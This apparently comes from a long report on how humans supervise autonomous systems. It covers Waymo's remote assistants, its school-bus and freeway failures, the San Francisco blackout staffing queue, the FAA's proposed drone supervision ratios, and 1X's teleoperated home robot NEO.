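Typical one-way delays between cars and remote assistants ranged from 100 milliseconds to at least 300. May Mobility reported 100 to 140 milliseconds, with a worst case of 500. Waymo's median was 150 for its American centres and 250 for those abroad, and Nuro reported 200. Motional's delay was 300 milliseconds from the car to the assistant and 80 in the other direction. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. No federal standard sets a limit.

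Markey's office treats these delays as a serious danger and cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving unsafe. The danger seems smaller for remote advice, because Waymo's assistants don't help avoid collisions, and a person who takes several seconds to study a scene adds far more delay than the network does. An old picture can still mislead an assistant about whether a gap in traffic is open, so the car has to check the advice again when it arrives.

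About half of Waymo's remote assistants work in the Philippines. No other company in the investigation employs remote staff overseas. The assistants in the Philippines must hold a Philippine driving licence, and Waymo trains them on American road rules, but Markey's office argues that this is no substitute for passing an American driving test. The concern is reasonable, though the best-documented mistake by a Waymo remote assistant was made by one in Michigan.

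### The school bus in Austin

American drivers must generally stop when a school bus stops to load or unload children with its red lights flashing. In autumn 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Georgia stopped for a bus and then drove around its front, near children getting off. Officials in Texas counted at least 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars between the start of the school year and December, as Reuters reported in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026).

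Waymo updated the software on November 17 and issued a formal recall in December. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company believed its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers. Waymo therefore turned down a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

Eight weeks after the update, shortly before 8 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin came upon a school bus loading students. School Bus Fleet (2026) reported that the car stopped at first. Other vehicles drove past the bus, and the car then sent a prompt to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with its signals on. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. The preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*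 (2026) records six vehicles passing the bus and no crash.

Markey's office asked whether the assistant lacked an American licence or was looking at an outdated picture. The location makes the first explanation unlikely. The second is possible, but a bus loading children stays stopped for much longer than the usual delay on Waymo's network. The assistant may have misread the scene, perhaps because other drivers were going past without stopping. The NTSB has not yet given a cause.

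The case also shows a limit on the car's ability to reject advice. Its software can check a suggested path for obstacles, but it has much less to go on when checking the answer to a question it sent because its own sensor data was unclear. The road past the bus may well have been clear, in which case an obstacle check would not have stopped the car. A wrong "no" is also more dangerous than a wrong "yes", because it can put a child in front of a moving car rather than delay the passenger by a minute. Waymo could require a second assistant to agree before a car leaves this kind of stop. If each assistant made the mistake once in a hundred times, and their errors were independent, both would make it once in ten thousand times.

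Violations continued after January. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The inquiry covered nearly 3,000 vehicles. Most of the violations had come after Waymo announced that the fix was in place, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

### Adviser or driver

Waymo considers its cars autonomous even though they sometimes rely on a person to identify what their sensors detect. It says that remote assistants give advice, which the software may use or reject, and that the software does all of the driving. At a Senate hearing in February 2026, the company described an assistant's contribution as "just one additional input".

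Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, thinks this phrase proves very little. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he points out that the accelerator pedal in a modern car is also only one of the inputs a computer uses to set the power sent to the wheels, yet the person pressing it is still considered to be driving. He argues that someone who tells the car the colour of a traffic light is completing part of the driving task, and he mentions a reported Waymo mishap that involved this. On his view, one could say that the car drops from level 4 to level 2 for a few tens of seconds while it gets help, then returns to level 4.

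The level 2 label doesn't fit very well, because a Waymo assistant sees the road only after a request and cannot brake the car. Waymo's term, "remote assistance", fits the SAE standard better. One of the standard's examples of remote assistance is a person who looks through the car's cameras and identifies an object in the lane as an empty bag that the car can safely drive over.

Koopman has a stronger argument about responsibility. The standard counts recognising objects and events as part of driving, and in Austin, whether the assistant recognised the bus determined what the car did next. Whether the law calls that person a driver affects which licence they need, which country's rules apply to them and who is responsible for a mistake. A company could accept those duties without agreeing that its cars are less than autonomous. Koopman himself says that what matters is whether the car and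 the assistant together are acceptably safe.

### The injury record and the recalls

Crash statistics are the best available evidence of how safe Waymo's cars are with remote assistance, because they measure the combined result of the software and the people who help it. In February 2026 McNamara reported that over Waymo's first 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel, its cars had been in 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that by November the company was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes causing any injury.

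To get these figures, Waymo divides the number of crashes its cars have had, regardless of fault, by the miles they have driven without a person at the wheel. It then compares the result with an estimate for human drivers, based mainly on police crash records in the places where it operates. The human figure is less reliable because people don't report every minor crash, so Waymo has to estimate how many are missing. Serious crashes are less likely to be missed, but they are so much rarer that a handful can noticeably change the percentage. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars, so it is easier to beat than the crash rate of sober drivers in new cars.

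Waymo does this calculation itself, but outsiders can check much of it because the company sends its crash reports to NHTSA without asking the agency to hide the descriptions. A reduction of around 90% is too large to come entirely from weaknesses in the estimate for human drivers. On the roads it has used so far, Waymo's combination of software and remote staff very probably injures far fewer people than average human drivers would.

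Waymo's recall record is less flattering. US companies recall vehicles that have safety defects, which for Waymo usually means changing software on cars it already owns. Parks, in *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, counted six recalls by June 2026. They covered collisions with gates and chains, collisions with utility poles, and errors around towed vehicles, school buses, flooded roads and closed construction zones. Two more followed in November. One again concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. The second came after a car that had followed an officer's directions was in a collision when something briefly blocked its view of the officer.

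The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) attributes such failures to expansion, as more cars in more cities meet situations the company hasn't prepared them for. This explanation is plausible for flooded roads but less convincing for school buses and construction zones, where cars repeated a known mistake after Waymo had changed the software.

### California's freeway ban

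Waymo began offering freeway trips to the public in November 2025. By the following May, its cars had driven into closed construction areas 13 times, six in Phoenix and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area. The Phoenix cars had failed to recognise ramp closure signs. In some of the Bay Area cases, the software prioritised avoiding other hazards over staying out of the closed lanes. Waymo stopped freeway service on May 19. The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo recalls 3,871 Robotaxis after cars drove into active construction zones*. Freeway trips resumed in late July with new software.

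On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down. Rivers reports eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. None caused a collision or an injury.

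California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from all of the state's freeways on November 11. It called their freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working. A spokesman told KQED that this had happened despite the restrictions and fixes that followed the May incidents (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*). Waymo then suspended freeway trips in its other markets, which *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists as Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

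The ban still appears to be in force. On November 30 Rivers reported that freeway driving remained switched off across the fleet and that Waymo was still working on a fix. The DMV has set no date for a decision. To get the ban lifted, Waymo has to provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026).

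Remote assistants are poorly placed to prevent this kind of failure. A car that doesn't recognise a closure won't send a request for help with it, and nobody is watching the car to notice the mistake. Even if the car does send a request, an answer might take five seconds, and at 65 mph the car would travel about 145 metres in that time. It would have to slow down or stop to wait for the answer, which is itself dangerous on a freeway.

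### What an average leaves out

Waymo's injury record and the DMV's warning can both be right. An injury rate averages past harm over all the miles the cars have driven. Most of those miles are ordinary, so a car can do very well on them and still handle an unusual situation badly.

At February's pace of 4 million miles a week, the fleet would have driven about 23 million miles between October 1 and November 9. The eleven closed-lane incidents in that period amount to about one for every 2 million miles. Nobody was hurt, so the incidents did not add to the injury figures.

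The rate should also be calculated per closure rather than per mile, because road workers need to know how often a car that comes to a closure drives into it. Waymo has not published how many closures its cars came to. The cars entered about 1% of them if they came to 1,000, and 11% if they came to 100.

Eleven harmless incidents are too few to show that such incidents are safe. If one entry in five led to a collision, the chance of eleven entries without one would be 0.8 to the eleventh power, or about 9%. That chance is too high to rely on the record where people are working on foot.

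Cars running the same software also tend to make the same mistakes. When one human driver misreads a row of cones, the next may well read it correctly, but three Waymo cars entered the same closure on Route 101. A human driver's error rate is therefore a better guide to how the next driver will perform than one Waymo car's good record is to how the fleet will handle a new situation.

The average is still the right figure for someone choosing between a Waymo and an ordinary taxi across town, and a city that banned the cars because of their rare failures might well end up with more injuries. A company can get better evidence about a particular hazard by staging it on a closed track or by sending cars past real closures with a person ready to brake. Waymo is doing some of this now, and *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the company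 plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

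## The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On Saturday, December 20, 2025, a fire at a Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and by evening Waymo's driverless taxis were stopped at intersections with their hazard lights on, some in front of fire engines and buses. Many were waiting for a reply from remote assistants, who were receiving questions faster than they could answer them.

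### How the queue built up

Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car also asks an assistant to confirm that it may go. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi services, that the car waits for this answer, though with most requests it can move on before anyone replies. In *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a post from the week after the blackout, Waymo explained that it adopted this check out of caution in its early days and that the check had worked in smaller outages.

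Some traffic signals failed as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for about five hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and answers slowed. Cars waiting for answers stayed where they were, which made the traffic worse. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and directed its cars to pull over and park so it could bring them back to its depots in waves. It resumed service in most of the city the next day.

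Waymo's staff later said they hadn't stopped sooner because PG&E's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic and because Waymo's practice was to let passengers finish their trips.

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* reported that outside experts at first suspected the cars had lost contact with remote staff because the outage had also knocked out mobile networks. In its filing to the CPUC, Waymo blamed the volume of requests and did not mention the network, but both could have contributed.

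### Cars or stoppages

Waymo told the CPUC that 829 of its cars spent some time in the blacked-out area between noon and 11 p.m., and that they had 1,593 stoppages there. The CPUC defines a stoppage as a stop of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) wrote that "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" stalled. At most 829 cars could have stalled there, so the SFCTA seems to have reported stoppages as cars.

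The total also includes stops unrelated to dark signals, such as waits in heavy traffic, and Waymo did not say how many. Even if every stoppage had happened at a dark signal, fewer than one in four crossings would have involved a stoppage. However, the total does not include a car that blocked a junction for 119 seconds.

In over 96% of the 1,593 stoppages, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the rest manually. The SFCTA counts at least 63 such retrievals. First responders moved at least two of the cars.

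A few cars caused the worst harm. According to the SFCTA, at least three directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

The city had trouble reaching Waymo to report blocked streets. The Voice of San Francisco reported that the city's emergency managers called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times, and that one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually called Waymo's chief executive to get the cars off the road. Waymo said the surge in requests that kept its cars waiting had also slowed the hotline.

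### How many cars one person can serve

Fan-out, the number of machines one person can serve before some must wait, helps to show when such a queue will form. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich calculated it from two quantities. *Neglect time* (NT) is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after a person last attended to it, and IT is the time a person spends on each request. They called IT "interaction effort" because much of it is thinking, which is hard to time with a stopwatch.

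A robot runs for NT, then occupies the person for IT, and then starts again. It therefore needs the person for a fraction IT/(NT + IT) of the time, and one person can serve

FO = (NT + IT)/IT = NT/IT + 1

robots. The extra 1 is the robot that the person is helping while the others run.

Waymo and its competitors don't publish their request rates, so the rates here are invented. Suppose 1,000 cars are on the road and each sends a 30-second request once per hour of driving. One person can serve 3,600/30 + 1 = 121 cars, so nine people can serve the whole fleet. If a blackout makes each car send a request every five minutes, one person can serve only 300/30 + 1 = 11 cars, and the fleet needs 91 people.

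Suppose 70 assistants, about the number Waymo had on duty worldwide in February 2026, all worked on these 1,000 cars. They would clear 140 requests a minute, as many as 700 moving cars would send. Another 70 cars would be getting help, and 230 would be waiting. If each request took 60 seconds instead of 30, perhaps because a gridlocked junction is harder to judge, the assistants would clear only 70 a minute. Then 350 cars would be moving and 580 would be waiting.

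| Time between requests | Length of request | Cars per assistant | Assistants needed for 1,000 cars | Cars waiting with 70 assistants | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 seconds | 121 | 9 | Almost none | Almost none |
| 7 minutes | 30 seconds | 15 | 67 | A few | A few seconds |
| 5 minutes | 30 seconds | 11 | 91 | 230 | 1.6 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 60 seconds | 6 | 167 | 580 | 8.3 minutes |

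The share of cars standing still rises sharply between the second and third rows. A team that just keeps up when each car sends a request every seven minutes has 30% of the fleet standing still when each sends one every five. The average car in the third row is stationary for 2.1 minutes, including the half-minute it takes to answer, which is just long enough to count as a stoppage in California.

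Olsen and Goodrich warned that neglect time depends on a robot's surroundings as well as its abilities. In their example, a simple robot crossing a field stops whenever it meets a tree or rock, so its neglect time falls if the obstacles are closer together. In San Francisco, the software did not change between noon and 6 p.m., but the streets became much harder to navigate.

The formula also overestimates how many robots a person can serve. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) tested the two most common fan-out models and found this problem in both. It distinguishes how long a robot can manage alone from how long a person believes it can, and fan-out falls as the gap grows. A gap like this may have contributed to the San Francisco queue. If Waymo is right that its cars could usually handle dark signals themselves, a check from its early days took up assistants' time with questions the software could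 have answered.

### Staffing for an average

A company that plans its staffing around average demand relies on its cars requesting help at different times. If 1,000 cars each send one request an hour at random times, and each request takes 30 seconds to handle, an average of about eight will be open at once. The number will sometimes reach 12 or 15 by chance, but 20 assistants will almost always be enough.

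If the same 1,000 requests arrive within one minute, the 20 assistants need 25 minutes to answer them, even though the average for the hour hasn't changed. Seventy assistants would need seven and a half minutes. To answer everyone within a minute, the company would need 500 assistants, nearly all of whom would be idle on an ordinary day.

A blackout can cause hundreds of cars to request remote help at once. The stopped cars then hold up others, some of which may also need help. Drawing on staff who normally serve other cities helps in a local emergency, but it could leave a car in Phoenix waiting for help because of a fire in San Francisco.

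Hiring more assistants is therefore an expensive way to handle this kind of surge. Reducing the number of requests is usually cheaper, particularly when every car is sending the same one.

### When stopping is not a safe state

Engineers often treat stopping as the cautious choice, and for one uncertain car it usually is. A car that waits ten seconds at a dark signal delays a few people and avoids a possible collision, but if it is still there ten minutes later, it may be delaying an ambulance.

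A car parked off the road is generally in a safe state, but a car stopped in a junction is safe only briefly. Waymo's design was safe as long as the cars got answers quickly. Nothing in the company's account suggests that a car would stop waiting after a set time and do something else, as Aurora's driverless trucks would.

A time limit on waiting for an answer would have created risks in San Francisco. A car that went ahead without an answer would have lost the protection the check was meant to give, and a car in gridlock may be unable to reach the kerb. But waiting was also risky, and most of that risk fell on other people.

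Human drivers were also stuck that evening, and the city had advised residents to stay at home. But a human driver who sees a fire engine in the mirror can at least edge onto the pavement. A deputy fire chief recalled that a firefighter had to leave an emergency scene to deal with a Waymo car that had driven into it (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

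### Other fleets that stopped

Robotaxis had blocked San Francisco's streets before the blackout, but in smaller numbers. City officials documented dozens of cases of autonomous vehicles stopping unexpectedly and holding up traffic in the months before the CPUC approved Waymo's commercial service in August 2023, according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*.

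The nearest equivalent abroad happened in Wuhan, China, on the night of March 31, 2026, when more than 100 cars run by Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, stopped at about the same time. Reports began reaching the city's traffic police at 8:57 p.m. *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026) reported that some passengers stayed inside for up to 90 minutes because they couldn't open the doors or were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. More than a week later, nobody had publicly explained the failure. If a fault in a shared system caused it, more advisers might not have prevented it, but the passengers would still have needed people to get them out.

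Waymo has had two more such episodes in San Francisco since the blackout. On July 4, 2026, some of its cars ran out of charge in holiday gridlock and blocked traffic, according to *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026). On November 18, the company paused service in the city after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused jams, according to *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026). Neither episode tested the repairs Waymo made after the blackout, because dark signals were not the problem, but both show that other events can stop several cars at once.

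### What Waymo changed and what it withheld

Waymo's main fix lets the company mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop without first sending a request. The company also set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It told the city that it had given its hotline staff more training and created a way to rank urgent problems.

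The regional setting addresses the right bottleneck. In the invented example, returning each car to one request an hour, from one every five minutes, would cut the staff needed from 91 to nine. The setting also replaces hundreds of small human checks with one large one. Somebody has to notice the outage, mark the right area and update it as power returns, and a mistake could affect every car in the area. On December 20, nearly an hour passed between the surge in requests and the decision to suspend service, so the alert will help only if the people who receive it act faster than that.

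Outsiders have struggled to judge the response because Waymo released information slowly. At a CPUC conference on January 9, 2026, its representative declined to give the number of stalled vehicles or a timeline, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, in a filing to the commission, Waymo published a timeline and the number of stoppages, but not the number of stalled vehicles. It also said that the event raised no safety or reliability issue that the current rulemaking should address.

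On March 2, a committee of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, publicly questioned Waymo. The company apologised and took responsibility for the poor communication, but declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic, how many remote staff it had per operating vehicle, or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster.

The supervisors could do little about the refusals because the state, not the city, regulates robotaxis. Bilal Mahmood, who had called for the hearing, contrasted the 53 minutes on hold with the 30-second limit in a new state law.

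### Proof for an earthquake

Philip Koopman, the engineer who disputes Waymo's description of its assistants as mere advisers, called the blackout an "operational management failure". In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, he argued regulators would be derelict if they did not now require "some sort of proof that the earthquake scenario will be handled properly". He also suggested that Waymo hold disaster drills at its test sites and invite city officials.

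Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University and used to advise NHTSA, wants the federal government to regulate remote operations and require backup staff for catastrophic failures. Both think that robotaxi companies should need additional permits once their fleets pass a certain size. This makes sense given how the queue works, since a tow truck can clear ten cars that stop together, but 800 can obstruct a whole district.

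Koopman's demand seems reasonable, and an earthquake would be a much harder test than the blackout. It could bring down the mobile network, and then Waymo might be unable to alert its cars to the emergency and the cars might be unable to contact the company. It could also block roads and damage the depots. Even on December 20, Waymo began recalling some cars at about 3 p.m. because its own facilities had lost power.

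A company could cheaply test parts of this, though no drill can reproduce all of it. It could send its assistants a thousand simulated requests in a minute and publish how long the last request went unanswered. On a closed site, it could cut the connection to fifty cars in simulated traffic and count how many cleared a path for an ambulance. A regulator could then set a pass mark for each test.

### A limit on drones per person

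The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has proposed a direct limit on how many drones one person may supervise. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that under the current rules, Part 107, most commercial drone pilots must keep the aircraft in sight, or have observers do so, unless the FAA grants a waiver. In August 2025 the agency published a proposal, Part 108, that would make it routine to fly drones beyond the operator's sight.

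The FAA reasoned that as drones become more autonomous, "the role of the pilot has and will continue to decrease" (quoted in DroneXL, 2025), so its proposal has no pilot role. FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS* describes two other jobs. An *operations supervisor* is responsible for the safety and security of the whole operation, including staff training. A *flight coordinator* directly oversees the aircraft and may have several in the air at once.

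A coordinator would need at least five hours' experience with the specific drone model, according to Pilot Institute, a drone training company. Staff could work no more than 14 hours a day and 50 hours a week. Collision avoidance would depend mostly on software, which compares planned routes before take-off and steers around other aircraft during flight.

Under the proposal, a company could not give a coordinator more drones than that person can safely manage "under normal and emergency conditions" (Nilsson, 2025, *The BVLOS Rulemaking*). Each manufacturer would have to state the ratio of drones to coordinators in its manual. A company flying under a permit, the simpler form of approval, could operate at most 100 delivery drones or 25 surveying drones. These caps apply to drones flying at the same time, according to DRONELIFE. An operating certificate would often remove the cap, but the FAA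 would review the operation more closely and require a formal safety management system.

In the invented robotaxi example, one assistant could serve 121 cars in normal conditions but only 11 in the blackout. Because of the word "emergency", a rule of this kind would set the limit at 11. The company would have to employ about 11 times as many assistants or show that its cars send fewer requests for help in an emergency. That would push it to fix a problem like the dark-signal check before a blackout exposed it.

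The proposal gives no general number for the ratio, so the ratio depends on which emergencies the manufacturer tests and how strictly the FAA checks the results. A failing motor on one drone is far easier to handle than a sudden storm that affects all 100. Drones also can't wait as long for help as cars can, because they must land before their batteries run out.

The rule is not yet in force. DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025) reports more than 3,000 public comments by October 2025. The government then missed the February 1, 2026, deadline President Trump had set by executive order. DroneXL (2026) attributes the delay to a dispute over which aircraft must give way. Drones now yield to all crewed aircraft, but under the proposal some crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position would have to yield to drones, mainly at low altitude away from airports and crowded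 areas. The dispute is partly about supervision, because a coordinator with dozens of distant drones cannot look out for a small plane that the drones' equipment fails to detect.

The FAA reopened the proposal for comments on this question in January 2026 and sent a final version for White House review on July 10. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the review was still under way on December 3, four days before Congress's deadline for issuing the rule.

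## Humanoid robots in homes and delivery robots on pavements

1X, a robotics company founded in Norway and now based in California, plans to start with one person per machine, whereas drone operators want one person to supervise dozens of aircraft. Its NEO is a humanoid robot for the home that is 168 cm tall, weighs 30 kg and costs $20,000 or $499 a month. When NEO meets a chore it hasn't learned, a 1X employee wearing a virtual reality headset can control its body remotely. This is called teleoperation, and it involves much closer control than the advice Waymo's remote assistants give. 1X uses recordings of teleoperation to train NEO to need less help.

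### What NEO does alone

In *NEO Home Robot Order Today*, Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) promised that from the first day NEO would open doors for guests, fetch items and turn off the lights at night. It would also hold conversations and find its own way around the house. The owner can give it a list of chores and a time to do them. For a chore it doesn't know, the owner books a "1X Expert".

The owner uses an app to set when the operator may take control and which tasks to do, according to The Jerusalem Post. The operator can't connect without the owner's approval. The operator sees the home through NEO's cameras, wearing a headset that Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* identifies as a Quest 3. The owner can blur people in the picture and mark rooms as no-go zones. A ring on the robot's head lights up during a session, according to the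 Russian magazine Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026).

Bernt Børnich, 1X's chief executive, has said that operators will do most of NEO's work at first. During a session, an operator directs everything the robot does and can stop it at any moment. The rest of the time, nobody at 1X is assigned to watch it, and the owner may be out, since 1X advertises NEO as a robot that people can leave working while they are away.

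### What testers found

Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* spent time with NEO before its launch in October 2025. DroneXL (2025) reported that the robot did none of its tasks autonomously. With an operator in control, it took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. It also took two minutes to fold a shirt and nearly fell over while closing the dishwasher, according to a passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo* (2025).

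That post called NEO "nothing but a scam" and predicted that 1X would never make it practically autonomous. The test, now more than a year old, doesn't support so strong a conclusion, but it does show a problem that better AI won't necessarily solve. The robot was slow and clumsy even with a person seeing and planning for it, so the limits that day were in its body or its link to the operator. 1X has worked on the body since then. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, describes hands that sense touch and control their grip force, but adds that NEO still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

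The operators are also expensive. If one costs 1X $20 an hour, 25 hours of help would use up a customer's $499 monthly fee. That is about 50 minutes a day, which at the speed Stern saw is enough time to load three items into a dishwasher ten times.

### How many homes have one

There is no good evidence that any paying customer had a NEO by early November 2026. Koetsier (2026), in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, called it "upcoming" on November 3 and reported that Børnich had promised robots in homes by the end of the year. Some employees were using detached NEO heads to run their televisions and other devices at home.

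1X has not published how many robots it has delivered. It opened a factory in Hayward, California, in the spring. The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots* reported that the first robots were going to the company's own laboratory and home-testing programmes. Segal's investor profile *1X* (2025) refers to "initial consumer deployments", but the units it describes went to 1X's own staff and early testers. According to the same profile, 1X had earlier planned to make thousands of robots in 2025 and tens of thousands in 2026.

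Preorders are a poor guide to sales. Under 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), a deposit buys a place on a waiting list, and 1X does not commit to when it will invite the customer to buy. The customer can get the deposit back until two weeks after that invitation.

Competitors are no further ahead with home robots. Tuesday Labs, a New York startup, is taking deposits for a two-legged home robot called Voxel, but *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that the company aims to deliver in 2028 or later and still has to redesign the hardware. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, tells customers that most tasks will need teleoperation for training.

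### Turning sessions into training

1X trains its robots mainly by *imitation learning*. While an operator uses the robot to fold a shirt, it records its camera images, the positions of its joints and how the operator moves them. 1X then trains a model to produce similar movements when it receives similar images. Segal reports that 1X's control model, Redwood, learned from both successful and failed attempts by NEO and an older wheeled robot called Eve. Redwood runs on a processor inside the robot and moves the legs and arms together, so that NEO can lean into a heavy door.

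1X also trains a *world model*, which predicts what the robot's cameras would see if it made a given movement. Engineers can use it to test a new version of the control software in many simulated kitchens before trying it in a real one. 1X has since announced that NEO uses the world model to generate its actions.

Copying an operator is hard because small errors accumulate. Suppose a chore takes 100 steps and the robot gets each one right 99% of the time. If it can't recover from a mistake, it will finish the chore on only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of its attempts. To finish 90% of them, it would need to get about 99.9% of the steps right. A mistake also puts the robot in a position that a skilled operator would rarely have been in, so the recordings contain few examples of what to do next. Sessions in which an operator rescues the robot after a mistake are therefore especially useful for training.

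This gives 1X a reason to want recordings from many different homes. Børnich told Stern that the company can't improve NEO without its customers' data. As NEO improves, operators will see less of what it does, and what they see will mostly be the chores that are hardest for it.

### Privacy against supervision

An operator who can see a toddler behind the robot can stop it from stepping back, but the same view also shows the operator details of the household's private life, such as the bedroom and the post on the table.

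1X encrypts customers' data, restricts access to it, and lets owners review what they share, according to eWeek's *1X NEO Humanoid Robot Offers Home Chore Help*. The company also says that it doesn't sell the data or use it to build profiles, and that owners can opt out of helping to improve NEO. Børnich concedes that a security breach is always possible.

Critics reply that a breach of NEO would be worse than a breach of an ordinary camera, because the intruder would also control the robot's hands. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* raises the possibility of a "remote-controlled ransack of your home" and quotes a Reddit user's worry about police requests for footage. The opt-out gives owners less privacy than it appears to, because those who keep recordings out of training must still let an operator see the house if they want an unfamiliar chore done.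 The owner also gives permission on behalf of guests, children and cleaners, who may not know what the lit ring means.

At launch, 1X's written terms gave buyers few assurances. 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025), dated the day before preorders opened, covers website visits, payments and job applications but doesn't mention the robot's cameras. It allows 1X to give personal information to the police where the company thinks this is necessary or appropriate. Buyers must later accept separate terms of sale, which could be more specific.

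Private images taken by household robots have already leaked. In 2022, *MIT Technology Review* reported that pictures from test versions of the Roomba robot vacuum, including one of a woman on the toilet, had ended up on social media. Contract workers who were labelling the pictures to train AI had shared them. The people in the test had agreed to be recorded, but presumably not to have the pictures shared online. People other than a robot's live operator might also see inside a home, and a recording can outlast the operator's session by years.

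Some privacy controls reduce safety less than others. Blurring a person hides their identity and may hide a grimace of pain, but it still shows the operator where they are standing, which matters most for avoiding a collision. A no-go zone protects privacy and prevents accidents in that room if the robot obeys it. Switching off remote access gives the most privacy but leaves an autonomous robot with no supervisor unless someone is at home. 1X could offer something in between, such as sending an operator a short clip only after a fall or an unexpected contact.

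### Stopping a robot that balances

Cutting the power makes most factory robot arms safe, because brakes lock the joints when the current stops. But a two-legged robot needs power to stay upright. If someone presses an emergency button that cuts the power, the robot falls, possibly onto that person.

By a rough calculation, a stiff pole of NEO's height starting from a 5-degree lean would take about 1.2 seconds to hit the floor. Its top would land at √(3 × 9.8 × 1.68) ≈ 7 metres per second, or 16 mph. A limp robot would fold at the knees and hips, but would not land much more slowly. Drivers in the takeover experiments needed more than 1.2 seconds on average, so a remote operator is very unlikely to catch a falling robot. The onboard software therefore has to keep the robot balanced, even when a person is controlling its hands.

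Makers can reduce the harm by making the robot light and soft. The energy of a fall is roughly the robot's weight multiplied by the height of its centre of mass. For NEO, which weighs 30 kg and has its centre of mass 0.84 metres above the ground, that is about 250 joules. Unitree's H2, which is 1.8 metres tall and weighs 70 kg, would release about 620 joules. NEO also has a padded body made of a polymer lattice, and its motors pull on tendons, which 1X says makes its movements gentle and lets its limbs give way when they touch someone.

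Limits on force and speed help when a robot's arm bumps into somebody, but they don't reduce the robot's weight. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for factory arms that work beside people, limits steady force on the face to 65 newtons. NEO weighs about 294 newtons and can carry another 25 kg.

The robot can also sit or kneel before the power goes off. IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, allows an emergency stop to bring a machine to rest under control and only then cut its power. Kneeling might halve the height of NEO's centre of mass, and with it the energy of any later fall. But it takes a second or two and needs clear floor, working joints and working software. If the balance software has failed, the robot can't use it to kneel safely, and its light body and padding have to limit the harm from a fall.

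Safety standards are only starting to cover humanoid robots in homes. ISO 13482, published in 2014, covers personal care robots, including mobile servants in the home. It requires makers to assess hazards such as collisions and instability, but it came out well before anyone sold humanoids for housework. The draft ISO 25785-1 covers robots that must actively keep their balance, but it is for industrial robots, and a family with a toddler can't train everyone in the home or mark off the floor as a factory can.

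Humanoid robots can also cause ordinary household damage. *Convivir durante un año con un robot humanoide implica algunas «cuestiones prácticas»* (Alvy, 2026) describes the year that historian Emily Kate Genatowski spent living with one. The robot broke her crockery, and no company would insure it.

### The longer record of pavement robots

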